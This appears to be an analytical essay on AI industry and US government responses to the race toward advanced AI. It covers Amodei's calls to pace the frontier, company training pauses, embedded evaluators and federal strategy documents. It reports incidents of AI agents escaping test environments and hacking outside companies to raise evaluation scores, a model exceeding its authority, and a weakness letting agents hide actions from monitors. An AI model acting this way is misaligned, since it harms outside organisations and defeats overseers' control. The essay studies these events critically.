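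Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagined a loss of control in which "self-sovereign" agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes his view that a genuine loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act". His scenario is close to the strict definition of loss of control, because an agent that pays for its own computers has no single owner who can switch it off.

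### Amodei changes his mind

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned of a "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilisation-level damage, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. He also called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody could make them stop.

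Less than eight months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace". He gave two reasons for demanding more caution than before. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

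Changing course for stated reasons is better evidence of understanding than repeating a warning for years. Amodei also treated the attack as every frontier company's problem, not just OpenAI's. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that each company should act as if this one had happened to it. He also wrote that commercial competition could make the risks of AI more acute. On paper, this meets the third test about as well as any statement by a chief executive.

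He addressed what anyone would do with the extra time, a question that often embarrasses advocates of delay. He thought researchers could have done little with it in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

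His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
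3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The order makes sense in a trust dilemma. Evaluators inside each company would let every company know whether its rivals were keeping an agreement, giving it more of the confidence it needs to hold back. They would help little if each company preferred to race whatever the others did.

Anthropic has committed unconditionally to inspection, but not to slowing down. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. He is offering his competitors a slowdown that would put none of them at a competitive disadvantage, which may be the only kind they would accept. But if the plan works as intended, it would not show whether Anthropic would accept such a disadvantage for the sake of safety.

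### The exception for China

Amodei is less trusting about China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. To protect their lead, he wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger defences against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) notes that Amodei himself says the lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down.

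This view is older than the September essay. In February 2025, Schneider (2025) asked Amodei in *ChinaTalk* how he could favour export controls after warning about racing. Amodei replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed", and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. Anthropic has since argued, in a paper with two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage.

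If chip controls extend a six-month lead to 18 months, American companies have 12 more months to work on alignment. This argument is coherent, and Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of it, since a leader with a larger margin can take more safety precautions. But the argument leaves out the lead's effect on rivals. Stafford and colleagues found that a determined rival kept just behind may cut corners on safety because it has no other way to win.

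In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts more than he demonstrates about the danger of a Chinese lead. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage, and why anyone should assume that Americans would still control AI powerful enough to provide one. Katzke and Futerman's formal argument rests on the same objection.

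Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War and quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". The piece is mocking, but it points to a difficulty with the third step. If someone proposes joint restraint to a government but also wants to keep that government permanently behind, it may doubt that restraint is the aim.

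### What the rivals agreed to

The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview with a former Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations. Altman wrote that he agreed frontier AI development needs to be paced and that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right". Alberto lists Hassabis among the supporters in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

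In supporting the plan, Altman committed to more than Musk did. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan and that Musk named no policy. Musk's three words on social media commit xAI to nothing. Altman did match the commitment to evaluators, which is how a player in a trust dilemma should respond to a cooperative move.

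Altman has given more than one reason for slowing down. In an earlier podcast he said that society might need time to "harden around" new capabilities, which is more about defending against AI than controlling it. Kumari reports that he has also named two main risks: humans losing control of AI, and one person or company gaining too much power. The founders' earlier emails dwelt on the second risk.

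Axios's and Martin's accounts of the companies' position fit a trust dilemma better than a prisoner's dilemma, which is what both call it. Martin says that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, that assurance wouldn't matter, because each company would race even if it were sure the other would slow down. Inspection and binding rules could work if the leaders mean what they say, but only penalties could work if they would take advantage of a rival that slowed down.

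Even then, they would need to agree on what to limit. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred pacing to a pause. A company accused of going too fast could dispute the measurement.

### The November essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily.

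In the essay, he describes Anthropic's strategy as leading the field and pulling other companies towards better safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly, an admission that bears directly on the third test. He still thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Rivals did copy some of its safety practices, but no one, including him, has measured that benefit against the months everyone lost because Anthropic sped up the field.

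He also calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet in June Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and according to Axios it was the first frontier developer to do so explicitly. A company can want such a mechanism and hope never to use it, but the two statements together leave it unclear when Anthropic would support a pause.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. His answer would show whether he thinks a pause would be right but impossible, or whether he would go on building even if the whole world offered to stop, because he believes in the benefits of AI and in his ability to make it safe. The reasons Amodei gives fit both positions. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible,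 but thezvi finds no explanation of how it would discover this.

### Leaders who reject the argument

Some leaders have disagreed with the argument from the beginning. Musk has often described his quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page. In the *New York Times* version, Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources, with the best one winning, and called Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans. A person with that view could fully understand loss of control and still not consider it a disaster. The story comes mostly from Page's opponents and concerns a conversation more than a decade old, so it is weak evidence of what Google's leaders think today.

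Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, thinks the danger is overblown. In 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He compared people with these fears to someone in 1930 asking how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built one yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. He has also long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence.

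LeCun gives reasons for his rejection, and Amodei accepts half of it, since he too thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little. They disagree about what has happened since. Pachocki's essay contains a reply to LeCun's point about language models, which is that an AI system can become very dangerous by matching enough human abilities, even if it doesn't match them all. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far less capable than humans in many respects. Engineers also can't rely on the turbojet's history if a single failure might be irreversible, though LeCun would deny that this is possible.

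In a public letter in July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal version, unlike companies that would direct it centrally. He acknowledged new safety concerns and said that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Altman made a similar case in June 2015, calling individual empowerment the version of the future that "seems the safest". Spreading AI widely addresses the fear of a dictator, but it does less to prevent loss of control, because a misaligned system has more chances to escape when it has many owners.

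Chinese company leaders have said less about the dilemma. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI, that China could not remain a follower forever, and that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. These remarks describe the strategy of a competitor who is behind, and they don't show whether he has considered loss of control. The *ModelTalk* discussion in September 2026 described two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and Moonshot, as pressing on.

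### People who left

Resigning is a stronger signal of concern than signing a statement, because it requires a greater sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving because he would not contribute to a race between OpenAI and Anthropic to build systems that might be impossible to control. Unlike most critics of the race, he faulted his own employer as much as its rival, writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and accusing both of gambling with people's lives.

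Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to align a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His position shows that someone can understand the danger and still work on the technology. Hubinger may think that the work is more dangerous without people like him, whereas Coxon evidently thought that his own presence did not help enough.

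Earlier departures from OpenAI follow the same pattern. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, so he objected to how OpenAI was running the race rather than to the race itself. Daniel Kokotajlo left in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI said only later that it would not take such shares back.

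People who resign in protest are among the most worried, so their views can't be taken as typical of their colleagues'. But after such public departures, no leader at OpenAI or Anthropic can plausibly explain the company's haste by claiming never to have heard the argument.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspect that executives warn about AI for commercial gain, either because warnings advertise the product and help to sell shares or because regulation would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei proposed to slow the race, Anthropic was winning it, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Quartz had already described Amodei's January essay as partly "a positioning statement". Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse,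 but he objects to letting the industry police itself.

The theory that executives warn about safety to sell shares fits the facts poorly. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's September essay, and Martin describes the market's reaction as a strong incentive against slowing down. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. A delay can have other causes, including a falling market, but an executive who wanted only to raise the share price would be unlikely to say in the months before a sale that his industry was moving too fast to be safe.

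The theory about protecting the leaders is stronger, because the effect depends on what the rules limit. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on some measure, a follower's scores 90, and each gains 10 points a month, so the follower is one month behind. If a rule halves the pace for everyone, the gap is still 10 points but takes two months to close. If a rule stops all models at 110, the follower catches up within two months. Limits on the rate of progress therefore favour whoever is ahead when they begin, while a ceiling favours those behind. Amodei, whose company was ahead, included speed limits in his proposals.

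Other parts of Amodei's plan suggest that he isn't only trying to protect his company. In the November essay, which thezvi quotes at length, he argued that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas and that following the rules should not free a company from liability. Both positions expose Anthropic to costs. A purely self-interested company would ask Congress for one mild national law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

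What the companies pay others to say in private would be a better guide to their views than essays. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said in September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. Evaluators' access is a similar check, because a company has to choose between openness and its trade secrets. According to thezvi in December, the companies had let evaluators in but had not given them as much access as an employee has, partly to protect intellectual property.

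## What companies did when speed and safety conflicted

In 2026 several frontier developers had to choose between their schedule and a safety concern, and some stopped work. These decisions are the best evidence on the fourth test, which is whether a developer gives something up because of the dilemma. A developer that stops only out of concern for safety does not pass. Similarly, an airline that grounds its aircraft after a crash gives up revenue for safety, but it can do so without believing that competition between airlines caused the crash.

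| Date (2026) | Decision | What came before it | Length | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, announced 18 August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Attack on Hugging Face; signs that Astra had critical cyber abilities | Two weeks | Training time |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | The same two events | At least ten days | A later start |
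| August | Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and pauses riskier training environments | Claude models had entered real systems during tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Training time and test results |
| Disclosed mid-September | Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Not announced | An earlier release |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stops one training run, then most work on its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days at most | Training time and the affected model |
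| Reported 28 September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in internal tests | Open-ended | A flagship product |
| Since 1 October | OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access | Weaknesses found during the September pause | Until OpenAI trusts its safeguards | Practice on the live web |

### The attack and the first pause

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment onto the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had removed the models' usual guardrails because it intended to keep them inside the test area.

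The attack happened during development, long before any release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught it. A company can postpone a release while its researchers carry on, but if the danger arises in training, the company has to slow the research itself, which sets it back further.

Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August, the company said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that run went ahead on 28 August.

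During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't quantify either. It estimated that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors, so the increase in its total computing is smaller.

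Two details suggest that OpenAI was doing more than trying to reassure the public. It moved safety and alignment research into the new secure environments before work that would have made its models more capable. Also, when monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so uncertainty is now a reason to stop, at least within a single training run.

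### The second pause and how it ended

On 20 September, a research model in training gained internet access that OpenAI had meant to block. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*). It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own system in further tests.

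OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In its own report, OpenAI attributed the pause to the escape on 20 September. The bad publicity may still have affected how quickly the company acted and how prominently it publicized the pause.

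According to IANS, OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. OpenAI could have fixed the security gap and continued, so dropping the model suggests that it also worried about what the model had learned. The value of the abandoned work is unknown.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The usual figure for the length of the pause, 11 days, which appears in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, is measured from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped only the affected run. The wider pause lasted about six days if it began when OpenAI announced it.

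During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. They found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed. It then resumed frontier training without internet access and said it would keep that restriction until it had adequate safeguards. The restriction may turn out to be a larger sacrifice than the pause, because OpenAI can no longer train models on the live web, where they will eventually work, while a less cautious rival can.

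OpenAI decided for itself that it had met its conditions. On 22 October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but The Straits Times reports that neither group had verified the fixes.

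### Shelved and delayed models

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its flagship GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI remained in the market, releasing another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, days later. It could have made the same decision about Astra for purely commercial reasons, because few businesses want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions.

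Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its Claude models had earlier escaped supposedly sealed tests and entered outside organisations' systems, as Tom's Guide described in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Six months before, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause when safeguards fell behind. It paused anyway, which suggests that the written rule did not reliably predict what the company would do after an accident of its own.

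A company can delay a model for safety and still reject the dilemma, as Meta did. In mid-September Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. If each company can be relied on to hold back its own unsafe products, there is no dilemma. That position would be reasonable if companies lost business over unsafe models before those models did serious harm. It is less convincing for accidents inside a company, which customers don't see until afterwards.

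The leaders of Google and xAI supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, but reports on the year's pauses describe no comparable decision by either company. The two companies may have delayed models without announcing it. OpenAI had to explain itself because outsiders had been harmed, and a company that hasn't had a public accident has less reason to discuss its delays.

### What stopping cost, and what rivals gained

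OpenAI slowed down alone twice within three months, for at most 25 days in total, although company leaders often say that no developer can do this. The effect on its competitive position depends on its lead. A 25-day pause would leave OpenAI about five weeks ahead of a rival that had been two months behind and kept working at the same speed, but 25 days behind a rival that had been level. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a leader will take as much care as its lead allows, so a short pause may reveal more about how secure a company feels than about how much it would sacrifice for safety.

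No account of the pauses describes a rival speeding up to exploit them. A few weeks would hardly be enough to plan and finish a large training run, though a rival that carried on as usual would have gained some time. Anthropic's restrictions probably overlapped with OpenAI's in August, which would have reduced the advantage to either. Any overlap arose because both companies had accidents at about the same time, not because they had agreed to it.

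OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, which had the highest risk rating for cybersecurity, on 5 November, only five weeks after training resumed. This weakens the claim that any unilateral pause is ruinous. It is evidence that a leading company can recover from a brief pause, though not that a company could recover from a six-month one.

A longer pause would affect investors far more. Martin cites a projection that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP next year, which is roughly $750 billion in an economy of just over $30 trillion. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion each. A company that paused for a year would have to explain to lenders and shareholders why its new data centres were not producing a better model.

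The known sums for outside safety work are tiny by comparison. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or about $200 million a year, according to Tom's Guide. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about one ten-thousandth of the projected annual capital spending. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance because it leaves out the companies' own safety teams, and safety researchers also use the data centres. Even so, the people who check the companies have very little money relative to what the companies spend.

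Staffing is harder to measure. Tom's Guide repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on AGI and fewer than 200 focus on its safety. The ratio depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher, since an engineer who builds monitoring software might be counted in either group.

### The promise to let outsiders in

In September both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which could help each company to trust the other's restraint.

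Anthropic has largely kept the promise with one organisation. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

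Days before the promise, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings might reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs permission to publish. Accenture's weakness is its commercial ties to Anthropic, which pays it directly for its evaluation and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against this kind of tie.

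OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their task as finding out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect it.
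- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It also plans a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a research lab, will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, as set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers to make improvements, and will publish some of what it learns.

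These assessors will have access to material including unreleased models, source code and training data, but they will have less access than employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can also approve the individual assessors in many cases. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed.

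The assessors obtained some protection. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz, a blogger, welcomed the programme and the choice of partners but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

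Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knew what such work requires, though a dismissed employee may hold a grudge. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

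The investigation of the attack shows why time and access matter. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

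Even a thorough assessment of one training run would give a rival little assurance about the company's pace. METR could find that OpenAI had conducted its largest run with great care while a different team hurried another run that METR was not examining. To check an agreement to slow down, evaluators would need to know about all of a company's large runs and how much computing power each one uses. METR's broader access might make that possible at Anthropic. The first phase at OpenAI is designed to test safeguards, so competitors would learn much less about speed from it.

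### Accidents, lawsuits or understanding

The order of events favours the simplest explanation, that accidents forced the companies to stop. OpenAI paused training twice, each time after its own agents escaped, and resumed after making repairs. Axios paraphrased Altman as saying that the July attack "forced" the first pause. By October, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any company in that position has strong reasons to be seen acting responsibly.

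Legal exposure is one of those reasons. In November California sued OpenAI, and California's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports these allegations, which no court has yet judged. The suit came after both pauses, so it cannot have caused them, but OpenAI's lawyers could have seen such a case coming. Political pressure probably shaped the evaluator programme more directly. OpenAI linked the programme to the voluntary accord AI companies had signed at the White House and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

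Some of OpenAI's decisions go further than an accident or a lawsuit would require. The company delayed its largest planned run before it had started, to collect more evidence of alignment. It discarded a model whose training had penalised the bad behaviour. It also cut all frontier training off from the internet after repairing the weaknesses it had found. These choices make sense if the company's leaders think their next system may act against their wishes, so they support the first test and show a willingness to make sacrifices for caution.

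The second and third tests require a belief that the race itself makes such accidents more likely. A company acting on that belief would probably address its rivals when it stops. It might offer to extend its pause if they paused too, or publish what it had delayed so that they could safely do the same. In its August statement, OpenAI called alignment a challenge for the whole field but made no such offer. In September, Altman and Pachocki called for a slower pace, so OpenAI's leaders had the argument in mind. But their calls were separate from the pauses, and neither training pause depended on what a rival did.

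Accidents may also have led companies to act on risks they already understood. A safety team that has asked for more time all year is more likely to get it just after an attack than just before a launch. Internal records from July would show whether OpenAI's leaders already had plans for a slowdown or improvised one. For outsiders, the strongest evidence of understanding would be a long pause by a company that had suffered no accident, or a pause that continued after the repairs because rivals had agreed to stop too. The delay to OpenAI's largest run comes closest, but it also followed an attack.

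OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems appear, according to Condon. Pausing after each accident can work as long as the company can repair the damage and learn from it. After a loss of control in the strict sense, the company could do neither, so pausing then would be too late.

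## United States strategy documents, orders and officials

American companies decide how quickly to train and release a model, but the federal government can require tests, restrict chip sales or tell companies that the country has to win. Since October 2024, two presidents, an advisory commission and the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, have set out their aims for AI in documents and announcements. None of the seven in the table links racing to loss of control, so none passes the second or third test. They differ in whether they name the danger and in what they ask anyone to give up.

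| Document | Main aim | Loss of control | What anyone gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum on AI, October 2024 | Use AI for national security and keep the American lead | Something to test for | Nothing binding |
| Commission's AGI recommendation, November 2024 | Reach AGI first | Absent | Nothing |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Win the race | A research problem | Some research money |
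| Department of War AI strategy, January 2026 | Adopt AI faster than rivals | Possibly, as imperfect alignment | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Strengthen cyber defences | Absent | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Keep models working as intended | Misalignment and unintended hacking | Audits, if companies keep their word |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Keep the American lead | Absent from its announced task | Nothing yet |

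### A memorandum and a crash programme

President Joe Biden signed the National Security Memorandum on AI in October 2024. He wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly, and argued that losing America's technological edge would erode safety and democratic norms around the world. But he also told the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. The testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities.

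Checking whether a model acts maliciously on its own, or builds other models that do, goes beyond checking for misuse. Someone in Biden's White House evidently understood the argument about recursive self-improvement. But Biden did not ask whether competition leaves developers too little time to find or repair such a model, and by claiming that American leadership protects safety everywhere, he treated speed as part of the solution.

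A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI and acquiring it (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). It called for multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies. The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so its programme would have produced a system able to outthink the people running it. The recommendation does not mention loss of control. By contrast, physicists on the original Manhattan Project checked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere before they tested the bomb.

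The commission's 2025 report called for another national race, to be first in quantum computing by 2030. President Donald Trump also used the Manhattan Project comparison in November 2025, for the Genesis Mission, but that programme applies AI to scientific research and does not aim at AGI.

### The Action Plan and its cautious pages

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. He released his own strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in July. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the plan's central claim is that winning the race is an economic and national security imperative. In his introduction to the plan, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological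 dominance".

A few pages of the plan are more cautious. The plan concedes that people poorly understand the inner workings of frontier systems and often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. It calls on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund research on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and AI control (keeping a system in check even if its goals are wrong).

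Both kinds of research bear directly on loss of control. But the officials' stated reason for them is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, which someone worried only about reliability could also say. The plan also sets no pace for the research, and nothing in it would make anyone wait if capabilities advanced faster than interpretability.

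In any case, the plan could not require companies to wait. The AGORA database of AI rules, in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan*, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government. When Trump tried to change the rules for companies, he mostly tried to loosen them. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the plan's call to remove "onerous regulations" and a December 2025 order against the states' varying AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The measure never became law, but its supporters warned that the country would lose the AI arms race to China without it, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025).

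### Thirty days before release

By the spring of 2026 the White House was considering a modest delay of its own to the release of advanced models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that early drafts of an order asked developers to give the government access to these models 90 days before release. Trump postponed the signing in May, and the order he signed on 2 June asks for 30 days. Defense One covered it under the headline *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

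Under Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials design classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency uses them to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government select these partners together, so that organisations such as hospitals, banks and utilities can repair their defences before attackers have similar tools. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

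This procedure selects models for scrutiny only by their cyber skill, so it would cover a highly capable but obedient model and miss a weaker one that deceived its makers. Trump also told prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers. The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. No criminal was directing them, and OpenAI had not yet released them.

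The order passes a weak version of the fourth test, because in it the administration asks companies for time. But a company loses nothing by letting the government observe if it spends the 30 days on its own final checks, and it can decline if agreeing would put it at a disadvantage. The cut from 90 days also suggests that the administration was willing to request only a short delay, even though companies could refuse.

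The scheme can also do little to reassure competitors, because a developer that cannot see what its rivals have agreed to has no more reason to trust them than before. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework that officials had drawn up under the order, and objected to a confidential process. In Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, calls parts of the order "a rehash" of Biden's 2023 order and says that Trump is redoing what he had "hastily dismantled".

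### The White House Accord

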